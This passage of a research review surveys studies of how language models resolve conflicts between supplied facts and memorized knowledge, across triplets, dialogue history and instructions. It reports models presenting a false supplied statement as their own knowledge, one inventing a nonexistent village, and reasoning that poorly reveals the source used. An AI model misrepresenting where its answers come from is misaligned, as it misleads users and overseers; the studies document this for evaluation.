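| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company's founder | 7% | 0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |

The correlation is weakest for the two relations that most models have memorized well. For the others, much of it probably arises because larger models have memorized more facts. Suppose a small model has memorized 20% of the authors and gives the true one in 10% of conflicts, while a large model has memorized 80% and gives the true one in 40%. The large model returns four times as many remembered answers, but both models return half of what they have memorized. Dividing each model's remembered answers by its baseline would roughly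 correct for this. Some association with size remains, though, even for capitals and languages.

### Post-training, wording and longer passages

Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, had no consistent effect on the share of remembered answers. It lowered the share by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, the share was 20.9 points higher in the ordinary assistant versions than in the base models, but 5 points lower in the reasoning versions. Some individual results were more extreme. For facts about who wrote a book, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised it by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 assistant of the same size.

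The wording of the question had an even larger effect. After the false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in answer to a plain question. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time. This may be because a question directly after a statement looks like a reading exercise, whereas "Of course" suggests a fact that everyone knows. Testing only one wording would have suggested that the model relied on the context either completely or almost not at all.

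Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models then used the context more often, by between 1 and 57 points, and 27 of them gave the supplied answer at least 90% of the time. Xie's main finding therefore holds for much newer models, although the reason is no clearer. Just stating the falsehood twice made the Pythia models follow it 85% to 97% of the time. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised use of the context from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it by 38.8 points in a Ministral-3 model.

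A model can repeat a supplied answer without using the supplied fact, as one of the smaller experiments shows. The researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is *not* London". The smallest Pythia model still answered with the supplied city 97% of the time, compared with 96% without the "not". It was apparently copying the city and ignoring the rest of the sentence. In the largest Pythia model, adding "not" reduced the share from 51% to 9%.

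All these prompts were plain text for the model to continue, without the formatting that marks a user's message and a chatbot's reply. The reasoning models could write only about ten tokens, which left no room to reason. This setup kept the comparison between models fair, but the percentages may be different for the same models in a chat.

### Putting false triplets into sentences

Models seldom reject a false triplet when their task is only to put it into words. One might expect them to reject it more often, because it is more like the one-sentence falsehood about Poland than like a fluent passage.

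Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, made triplets from questions about Czech and Slovak culture and history, then made false versions by replacing entities with others of the same type. Nine open-weight models turned both the true and false triplets into sentences in four languages. Another model, Kimi K3, rated each sentence's faithfulness to its triplets from 1 to 5. The sentences from false triplets scored only 0.049 points lower than those from true ones.

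The gap may be small because the models didn't recognize the falsehoods. When asked to sort the triplets into true, false and fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the smallest ones did little better than guessing. But in the largest models, the gap was just as small when the researchers grouped the triplets by the models' own labels (4.94 for true, 4.92 for false).

The choice of judge mattered more than the conflict did. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores, which agreed less well with human ratings, gave a penalty for false triplets of 0.177, more than three times the penalty from Kimi K3's scores. Kimi K3's scores were also biased, exceeding those of human annotators by 0.35 points on true triplets and 0.16 on false ones. The 0.19-point difference between these biases is nearly four times that smaller penalty, so the true penalty could easily be zero.

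Models still relied on memory in individual cases. When a false triplet dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value exactly. An average over thousands of sentences can hide such errors, which might matter a great deal to a developer.

Clear instructions may explain why such cases were rare. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes missing facts for a knowledge graph as triplets, then has a language model judge whether each one is true. In the version that judges sentences, Mistral-7B first writes each triplet as a sentence. With a prompt that just asked for a sentence, it preserved the meaning of 462 out of 500 triplets and altered the other 38, or about 8%, typically by turning a false claim into one that seemed valid. After the researchers told it to convert each triplet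 as it was, whether valid or not, and to avoid negative wording, it preserved all 500.

The 8% probably understates how often the model corrected falsehoods, because some of the 500 triplets were presumably true and needed no correction. If half were false, as in the group's main test, and the model altered only those, it rewrote about 15% of them. The success of the second prompt also shows that the model was able to write the false sentences, and that it had corrected some of them because the first request was unclear. Kochelka's group found that a stricter prompt made almost no difference, but their original prompt had already restricted the models to the supplied triplets.

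### Answering from a corrupted graph

Sui, He and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* Their benchmark, OKGQA, asks for paragraph-length answers to open questions, such as why Nixon chose to resign, and supplies facts as triplets from the DBpedia knowledge graph. To score an answer, a language model splits it into claims and checks each against Wikipedia. With an intact graph, supplying the triplets raised the share of GPT-4o's claims that Wikipedia supported from 55% to 73%.

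The researchers then damaged a growing share of the graph by swapping relations between triplets, replacing a relation with a similar but wrong one, connecting an entity to the wrong entity, or deleting triplets. When about half the graph was damaged, models that received separate triplets or chains of triplets did worse than models that reasoned step by step without a graph. With the similar but wrong relations, the graph's advantage was certain only up to about 40% damage. Models that received a connected piece of the graph were less affected by the damage.

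OKGQA measures whether answers are true, not whether they follow the supplied graph, so a model loses points for faithfully repeating a false triplet. Scores fell when the researchers damaged the graph, which suggests that the models were using it, because a model that ignored the graph would have scored the same. But deleting triplets also lowered the scores, even though a deletion contradicts nothing. Some of the decline under the other kinds of damage must therefore come from losing true facts, and only the rest from using false ones.

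### The missing dialogue experiment

No dialogue study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked that a chatbot remembers a fact, given it a triplet with a different tail entity, and recorded whether its reply names the remembered entity or the supplied one. Sheikhi and colleagues hid the names but left the facts true. Okonkwo and Arpinar supplied false triplets, but they changed the relations rather than the tail entities and compared whole replies. Kang and colleagues changed the tail entities in 2023, but they tested much smaller models.

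The existing results are not enough to predict confidently what such a study would find. A chatbot that only puts the triplet into words should follow a false one almost every time, much like the models in *Task Matters* that only had to copy a sentence. But in a conversation, the chatbot can also leave the doubtful fact out, mention it as a mistake, or talk about something else. An earlier turn may also have contained the true fact, which would put the chatbot in the same position as Xie's models when they were given evidence on both sides.

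### When resisting is good judgment

A model that answers "Germany" after reading about a war with Taiwan has used its memory, but it may still have processed the passage and rejected it as implausible. Longpre's group tested this by replacing a date or number with a name, which made no sense in context. T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They note that rejecting such a passage may be reasonable and could offer some protection against deliberate misinformation.

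In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions with false documents. For the tests that used their own documents, they kept only the 86 questions that every model could answer reliably without help. The models mostly adopted the document's answer, except on an older benchmark whose falsehoods were more blatant. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict between the document and the model's memory. Those responses were much more likely to keep the remembered answer, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes noted the conflict and followed the document anyway.

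Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks based on the false documents. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. The memorization ratio would measure both behaviors poorly, because it would leave out refusals and count an openly explained correction the same as a remembered answer given without comment. These two kinds of answer are very different for a user, since a chatbot that writes "the database lists Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany" shows which claim came from the database and which came from the model's memory.

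Another design avoids rewarding models for accepting falsehoods. *ParamMute* (2025) includes CoFaithfulQA, a dataset of questions on which the model's memory is wrong and the retrieved evidence is right. The researchers ask each question several times without evidence to find the model's usual answer, then look for cases in which it contradicts a correct passage. In an example from Xie's data, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff from memory as the producer of *The Cardinal*, but the producer was Otto Preminger. If a film chatbot received (The Cardinal, produced_by, Otto Preminger) and still named Ransohoff, its reply would be an error rather than a useful correction.

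Even then, the model has no internal way to identify its memory as the faulty source, because the conflict looks the same whether the triplet or the memory is false. A model that follows its input will do well on CoFaithfulQA but also repeat Longpre's falsehoods, so a developer needs both results to assess the drawbacks of following the input.

Repeating a supplied fact is also easier than reasoning from it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests whether models can accept a premise that contradicts their memory, such as Paris being outside France, and combine it with other facts they remember. It concludes that they lack a robust way to do this. A chatbot could therefore repeat a false triplet in one sentence and rely on the remembered fact in the next, and a test that checks only for the supplied name would miss the inconsistency.

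## Earlier turns and instructions

Most conflict tests give the model one false fact and one question. In a conversation, the model may have already named a film's director before it receives a triplet naming someone else. It may also have instructions about which source to use. Both the earlier answer and the instructions can change its response, but a test that asks a single question without instructions can't measure these effects.

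### When the model has already answered

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how an earlier answer affected five models. The 450 questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions built from Wikidata. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and put it in a confident sentence. For example, Gus Trikonis directed the obscure film *Supercock*, but the false statement was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter."

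Each model first answered the question on its own. It then received the false statement in three different ways:

| Version | Earlier in the conversation | Final message |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | False statement, then the question |
| Reminder | Nothing | "You said [the model's answer]. Now:", then the false statement and the question |
| Earlier answer | The question and the model's own answer | "New source disagrees.", then the false statement and the question |

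These are the shares of replies that followed the false statement:

| Model | Alone | Reminder | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 almost never resisted the statement alone, but they resisted it about 15% of the time when their own answer was in the conversation. A reminder made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. Jeripity Venkata suggests that such models treat a "You said" reminder as one more claim from the user, whereas an answer in the model's own turn creates a real conflict.

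However, the prompts don't isolate that effect. Only the last version includes "New source disagrees", which warns the model that the next sentence is disputed. The warning might have lowered the numbers even if the model had never answered. Adding it to the other two versions would have been an easy way to test this.

DeepSeek also kept its first answer less often than its fall to 53.4% suggests. It did so in only about 21% of its replies, while another 25.5% matched neither answer.

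### Famous facts

The questions fell into three equal bands according to how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page each month. The obscure band ran from 27 to 373 views and the famous one from about 2,900 to 492,000. Popularity made little difference to four of the models when the false statement came alone, but a large difference to most of them after an earlier answer:

| Model | Alone, obscure | Alone, famous | Earlier answer, obscure | Earlier answer, middle | Earlier answer, famous |
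|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

(The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate on famous facts, but in its results that is the rate on obscure ones.)

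In a regression, each 2.7-fold increase in page views cut the odds of following the false statement by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. For Gemini, the effect disappeared when the analysis counted replies that matched neither answer. The frequency of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry had no detectable effect.

Llama is a partial exception because it resisted false statements about famous subjects even when it hadn't given an earlier answer. Its gap between the obscure and famous bands was 23 points without an earlier answer and 31 with one, so most of the effect didn't depend on answering first.

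This may be because models are harder to sway on facts that appeared often in training, but they may also have learned more of the famous facts. When given no false statement, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 39.6%. Xie's group had dropped questions on which a model's memory wasn't firm, but Jeripity Venkata kept them all, so the "earlier answer" was often a wrong guess. Llama changed wrong answers more often than right ones. In the reminder version, it followed the false statement 83.0% of the time when its first answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right.

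Some false statements were also absurd, such as one naming Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model that stores a lot of information about Paul can reject this without retrieving his father's name, and models store more information about famous people. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the statement alone, the popularity effect weakened but remained statistically significant.

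One independent researcher did this work, and the scoring was crude. A program searched each reply for matching strings of at least six characters, so it could miss a short surname such as "Nolan". It also had no stated rule for negation, so it could have counted "David Nutter is not the director" as following the false statement. Models are most likely to produce such sentences when their replies support an earlier answer, so the true effect of an earlier answer could be larger than reported.

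### Opposite answers from the same reasoning

A second study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), fixed some of these problems. It used 200 PopQA questions, added a rule for negation, and changed the second message to "I found a source that says", followed by the false claim. The model then had to reason step by step and rate its confidence before answering.

In the second study, between 22% and 51% of replies about obscure facts matched neither answer, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false statement on 96.0% of obscure facts in the first study but on at most 49% in the second, where the other 51% of its replies hedged, named someone else or could not be classified. The questions, prompt and scoring all changed between the studies, so it's hard to know which change mattered most. Even so, the high rates in the first study probably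 depend heavily on asking for a quick answer.

The second study also tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals which source it used. It compared 71 pairs of replies in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated questions. For example, a false source described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude accepted this once and rejected it once, but both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar.

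Before comparing the texts, however, the researcher removed the phrases that would normally identify a model's source, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". The result still shows that the rest of the reasoning is a poor guide to that source.

The phrases can also be false. A program flagged 15.2% of Llama's replies that followed the false statement, and 3.6% to 6.2% of the other models', for presenting the statement as something the model knew independently. These figures are upper limits, because about 40% of the flags were mistaken. In one correctly flagged reply, the source had placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama claimed to have found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists.

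### Telling the model which source to use

An instruction had a much larger effect than an earlier answer. For 100 of the original questions, Jeripity Venkata showed each model the false statement with one of two instructions. One told the model to answer only from the document, without using prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

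With the first instruction, the reported rate of following the false statement was 100% for every model. With the second, it fell to between 6.1% and 70.8%. These percentages leave out replies that matched neither answer, but one can recover the counts from the breakdown by popularity. Gemini, for instance, followed the false statement in 6 of its 100 replies, so its reported rate of 11.8% must be based on 51 replies.

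| Model, told to use its own knowledge | Followed the false statement | Kept its own answer | Neither | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 | 70.8% |

The instruction was very effective at stopping the first three models from repeating the false name, but less effective at getting models to give the remembered name. The paper reports that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time, but by these counts it did so in 61 of 100 replies.

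For the two models that often disobeyed instructions, results still depended on how well known the fact was. DeepSeek followed the false statement on 76.5% of obscure facts and 39.4% of famous ones, and Llama on 55.9% and 27.3%.

Gemini hardly resisted the false name even after giving its own answer, but it seldom repeated that name when told to use its own knowledge, so it was able to resist. With no instruction, it seems to treat the supplied answer as the one the user wants, which is a reasonable reading of a message that states a fact and then asks about it.

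Sheikhi's stricter prompt had a much smaller effect on OpenDialKG, but it had less to change there because the facts were true and the original prompt already instructed the models to use them.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Instructions worked less well in *Task Matters*, where Sun, Bai and Dredze put the same contradictions into several tasks. One of their questions asks what most residents of the village of Kodimunai do for a living. The model remembers that they fish, and the passage says many of them work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. The right answer depends on the task:

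| Task | Instruction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The sentence from the passage |
| Context only | Use only the passage | IT, medicine and similar work |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage and use your own belief | Fishing |
| Both | Combine the passage with your own knowledge | Both answers |

The researchers first asked each model about both answers to a question in several wordings, and kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then gave the model passages that agreed with its memory, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage that credits Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, and one that credits a dance party is an implausible one. Except in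 the copying task, the models wrote an explanation and then chose from four options.

These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Model | No conflict | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |
| Memory only | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Memory only | Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| Context only | Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
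| Context only | Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |

In the context-only task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with no conflict. It therefore made both kinds of mistake, relying on memory when the instructions called for the passage and on the passage when they called for memory. Any claim that models rely too much on memory, or too much on the text they are given, depends on the task the experimenter chose.

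GPT-5.2's 33.7% seems hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.5, which repeated the false statement in only 5 of 100 replies when told to use its own knowledge. The newer model may be better at this, but the questions were also very different. PopQA's false statements were wrong, while the questions in *Task Matters* came from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable, and its plausible contradictions were real passages supporting the other answer. A person who read good evidence about Kodimunai might sincerely change their mind and then give the new answer as their own belief. The memory-only instruction also didn't warn that the passage might contain errors. Some of the GPT-5.2 replies scored as errors may therefore be sensible updates.

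The task that required both answers was the hardest for the smaller models. When the contradiction was plausible, none of the five open-weight models chose exactly the two right options in more than 2.1% of cases. They usually chose only one of the two answers, although the prompt included a warning that the source wasn't always reliable.

Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was right made models rely on the passage more. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% in the context-only task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% in the memory-only task. Repeating the original passage until it was as long as the explained version helped about as much or more when the task called for the passage's answer, and hurt accuracy less when it called for the answer from memory. In the tasks with two right answers, the remaining errors leaned toward whichever answer the input repeated most. Such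 repetition could easily happen by accident in a conversation, for example when a speaker mentions an actor, the chatbot repeats the name, and a triplet includes it again.

More forceful wording did not reliably help. The researchers compared "Try to answer based on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" in two small models. Mistral-7B's average score rose from 45.7 to 49.5, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. The researchers report that the pattern across conflicts stayed the same, but in this test Mistral did better on the context-only task with a contradiction than without one, the reverse of the main result.

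### Using the conversation as well as the facts

A reply can stick to the supplied facts and still ignore what the user said. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, suspected that models had learned to reply this way from training on FaithDial, a dataset whose replies stay strictly within the supplied text. They shortened the conversations given to GODEL-base, a small dialogue model trained on FaithDial. Its BLEU score against human replies fell only from 15.5 with the whole conversation to 14.3 with the latest message alone and 13.1 with no conversation. Removing the conversation slightly improved faithfulness as measured by FaithDial's automatic detector, which flagged 0.3% of the replies as unfaithful when the model was given everything and none when it was given only the facts.

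The group then edited FaithDial conversations so that the right reply depended on the history. In one, a user mentions early on that their sister is a baker in France, and later asks where else she could work. According to the supplied text, France has 34,000 bakeries and Germany has about 10,000, so the right reply suggests Germany. The last message names France again in the easy version, but in the hard version it asks about "a different country", so the model has to use the earlier mention of France. There are 1,080 examples of each version, and every supplied text includes a relevant fact and a distracting one.

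Human judges marked these shares of replies as correct:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base, trained on FaithDial | 23% | 10% |
| GODEL-base, trained on FaithDial | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on FaithDial | 36% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B, shown three examples | 26% | 13% |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 66% | 56% |
| Mixtral, shown three examples | 71% | 64% |

The gap of 7 to 13 points between the versions is the best estimate of how much trouble the earlier turns caused. Most of FLAN-base's failures had another cause, since it also failed 77% of the easy examples. In both versions, it failed to use even the latest message, copying or lightly rewording the entire supplied text 49% of the time and giving only the irrelevant fact 20% of the time.

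The automatic scores reflected none of this. FaithDial's detector flagged under 2% of FLAN-base's replies but 16% of the correct replies written by people, probably because those also drew on the conversation. LLM-KAT would have a similar limitation, because its extractor is not given the conversation.

Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARPEVAL*, turned the same conversations into a multiple-choice test with five wrong replies for each right one. In one example, a user who bakes bread asks which ingredients they need, and the supplied text lists the ingredients of both bread and cake. One wrong reply lists the cake ingredients. The other four are a true fact that isn't in the supplied text, a common fact about bread, a common fact about cake, and a stock phrase ("The best thing since sliced bread."). The experimenters calculate the probability the model assigns to each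 reply and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't write anything.

Guessing would score 17%, and the best open-weight models scored about 50%. For Qwen2.5-72B on the hard version, the choices were:

| Type of reply | Share chosen |
|---|---|
| Right reply | 48% |
| Irrelevant fact from the supplied text | 33% |
| Common fact about something in the text | 14% |
| Stock phrase | 4% |
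| Other fact missing from the text | 1% |

The most frequent error was therefore to rely on the wrong supplied fact. Only the common facts, and perhaps the last category, resemble the detachment from the supplied facts that Sheikhi's group wanted to prevent.

Scores on the easy version were usually within three points of those on the hard one, so the history again explains little of the failure. The scoring method may explain some of it. With three examples in both studies, what appears to be the same Mixtral model wrote a correct reply to 64% of the hard examples in the earlier study but ranked the correct reply first only 49.7% of the time in this one. A model can write a good answer and still assign a low probability to the experimenters' wording. The group tested no closed models, which it noted had done well at writing replies in the earlier study.

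### Longer conversations

Recent systems still lose accuracy when the information they need is spread over several messages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 complex questions into clues, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. They ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and several retrieval methods. On average, answer F1 was 5.1 points lower than when the user asked the full question at once, a relative loss of 11.7%. The loss varied widely between models. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.7.

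Worse retrieval can explain only part of the loss, because models scored 11.6 points lower on the conversations even when retrieval found every needed passage for both versions. Models also lost 4.0 points with no documents, so part of the problem is following a question that arrives in pieces. Repeating the earlier clues recovered the entire loss for some retrieval methods and part of it for the others.

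Instructions seem to last better than this might suggest. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a rule or fact at the start of a conversation and later checked whether their replies still respected it. The average success rate was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. It was highest for facts, at 93.7%. Gemini-3.1-Pro did much worse than the others, averaging 62.4% and dropping 10 points between the third and twelfth turns.

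In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule correctly in a separate copy of the conversation. Asking a chatbot to repeat its instructions would therefore be a poor way to check whether it is still sticking to its triplets.

A model's own earlier replies can also hurt its performance. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) revealed math problems piece by piece and compared conversations that included the model's earlier replies with ones that contained only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 of 48 problems with its replies included and 43 without them, while Mistral-7B solved 3 with them and 17 without. Removing the replies also shortened the input, so their content may not be the only cause of the difference.

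In a second test, three older models had to track quantities such as budgets and stock over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. Replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the current quantities raised accuracy by 52 to 59 points. Because the summary removed the need to track changes, this is evidence that such summaries help, but it doesn't establish why accuracy fell without them.

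Conversations about films are very different from math and stock-keeping tasks. In the OpenDialKG experiments, a wrong name in one reply could never affect the next, because Sheikhi's models received new triplets at every turn and always continued a conversation that people had written.

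## Real and invented entities

Sheikhi and colleagues hid names because they suspected that models use supplied facts less when they recognize the people and films involved. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested a broader version of this idea by comparing real entities with invented ones. They expected that a model would draw on the well-known rivalry between Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort when asked how friendly the two are, even after reading that Harry hugged Voldemort. If the model reads instead that Susie hugged Alia, it can judge their friendliness only from the hug.

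The researchers took 122 relations, such as a country's capital, from a public knowledge graph called YAGO. For each relation, they sampled 50 real entities from the graph, such as the singer Adele, and had GPT-4 invent 50 more of the same kind, such as a person named Udo König. They dropped invented names that appeared in the training data of the models they studied. They then built 600 short contexts per relation. A third were plain statements ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), a third added a word such as "definitely", and a third were negations. The six models came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often each real entity appeared in it.

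### Persuasion and susceptibility

The persuasion score measures how far one context moves a model's answers to a question about one entity:

persuasion(c, e) = Σ p(a | c, e) × ln[p(a | c, e) ÷ p(a | e)], summed over all answers a

Here p(a | c, e) is the probability of answer a when context c precedes the question about entity e, and p(a | e) is its probability without that particular context. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, measured in nats. It is zero if the context doesn't change the probabilities.

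Susceptibility is the average persuasion score over all the contexts:

susceptibility(e) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, e), summed over all contexts c

Strictly, p(a | e) is the model's average over the whole set of contexts, not its answer to the bare question. This makes susceptibility equal to the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. The simpler reading is close enough for an example with two possible answers, where the context supports the second one:

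| Entity | Without the context | With the context | Calculation | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) | 0.31 nats |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) | 0.49 nats |

If a second context about the familiar entity scored 0.05, that entity's susceptibility over the two would be 0.18.

The score depends on how far a context moves the answer probabilities. Had the familiar entity also moved to (0.05, 0.95), its score would have been 1.99, four times that of the unfamiliar one, even though both would have ended at the same probabilities. The direction of the move doesn't affect the score, so a context that argued for the second answer but moved the unfamiliar entity to (0.95, 0.05) would also score 0.49. Du and colleagues checked whether contexts that got the model to repeat their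 answer had higher persuasion scores than those that didn't. This was true for 59% of open questions but only 34% of yes-or-no questions.

### Results for the Pythia models

In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. For the relations without a significant difference, Du and colleagues suspect that the model knew little about the real entities either. This is plausible because many entities in a large knowledge graph are obscure. Models should know more of the entities in OpenDialKG, since Moon's group removed the obscure ones.

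The group also counted how often each real entity appeared within 50 words of its correct answer in the Pile. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, so frequency accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Rare entity-answer pairs had both high and low susceptibility scores, while very frequent pairs rarely had high ones.

These results are weaker evidence about supplied facts than they seem. Each entity appears in only six of the 600 contexts, and susceptibility weights every context equally, so 99% of the weight goes to sentences about something else. Even if a relevant sentence moved the answers ten times as far as an irrelevant one, the six relevant sentences would contribute only about 9% of the score. An invented country could score as highly susceptible because the model answers "Oz" after a sentence about Slovenia, a kind of reliance on context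 that no chatbot developer would want. A better score for this purpose would average over only the contexts that mention the entity.

The experiment also used the probabilities of the next token alone, which can't distinguish two answers that begin the same way.

### Frequency in newer models

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for a frequency effect in the 31 models of *Memory vs. Context?*, using their false statements about capitals. They estimated how common each country's name is in web pages, Wikipedia and news, and sorted the countries into ten groups. They counted a model as showing the effect if the rank correlation between frequency and remembered answers was at least 0.3 and the most common tenth of countries had at least five percentage points more remembered answers than the rarest. By this standard, 17 of the 31 models showed it. Several of the larger Qwen3 models did not:

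| Model | Remembered answers, rarest tenth | Remembered answers, most common tenth | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1% | 35.7% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 44.6% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 trained on a reported 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so it may have stored even rarely mentioned countries firmly enough that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, their estimate of frequency may not match Qwen3's training data, which is private.

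Neither explanation is enough alone. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were reportedly trained on the same amount of data, and both showed the effect clearly. A poor estimate of frequency should have hidden the effect in these models too. Size probably also matters, because a larger model can store more of the rare facts in the same text.

Qwen3-14B may have shown no frequency effect simply because it gave the remembered capital at most 2.4% of the time in any group, which left almost no room for a difference between groups. The same model nearly always gave the remembered capital when the false statement was followed by a sentence beginning "Of course" instead of a question, so an effect might have appeared with other wording. But Qwen3-Base-14B gave remembered answers 21% to 32% of the time in every group and still showed no trend, so low rates can't explain every case.

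None of this contradicts the results for invented entities. Even the rarest country in the test is real and appears many times in a large model's training data, while Udo König is an invented person. Frequency could stop mattering among known entities while the gap between known and unknown entities remains.

Popularity is an unreliable guide in other experiments too. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity had little effect in four of five models unless the model had already answered. Augenstein measured persuasion with a score based on Du's and reports that a fact's tendency to change was a better predictor of persuasion than its popularity.

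### From a name to a reply

The case for hiding names depends on a chain of claims about what happens inside the model:

1. A name the model knows triggers recall of facts about that entity.
2. Recalled facts compete with supplied facts.
3. A placeholder such as P1 triggers little recall.
4. The supplied facts therefore have more influence on the reply.

Answers alone can't confirm this, since a model might treat invented entities differently for some other reason. Several groups have looked for the steps in the model's internal activity.

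All these models are transformers. Their attention heads move information between positions in the text, and their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. When a model recalls a fact, MLPs at the position of the name first add information about the entity. Attention heads in later layers then copy the relevant part to the position where the answer begins.

### Recognizing a name

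Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that responded to only one group. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the nonexistent player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men".

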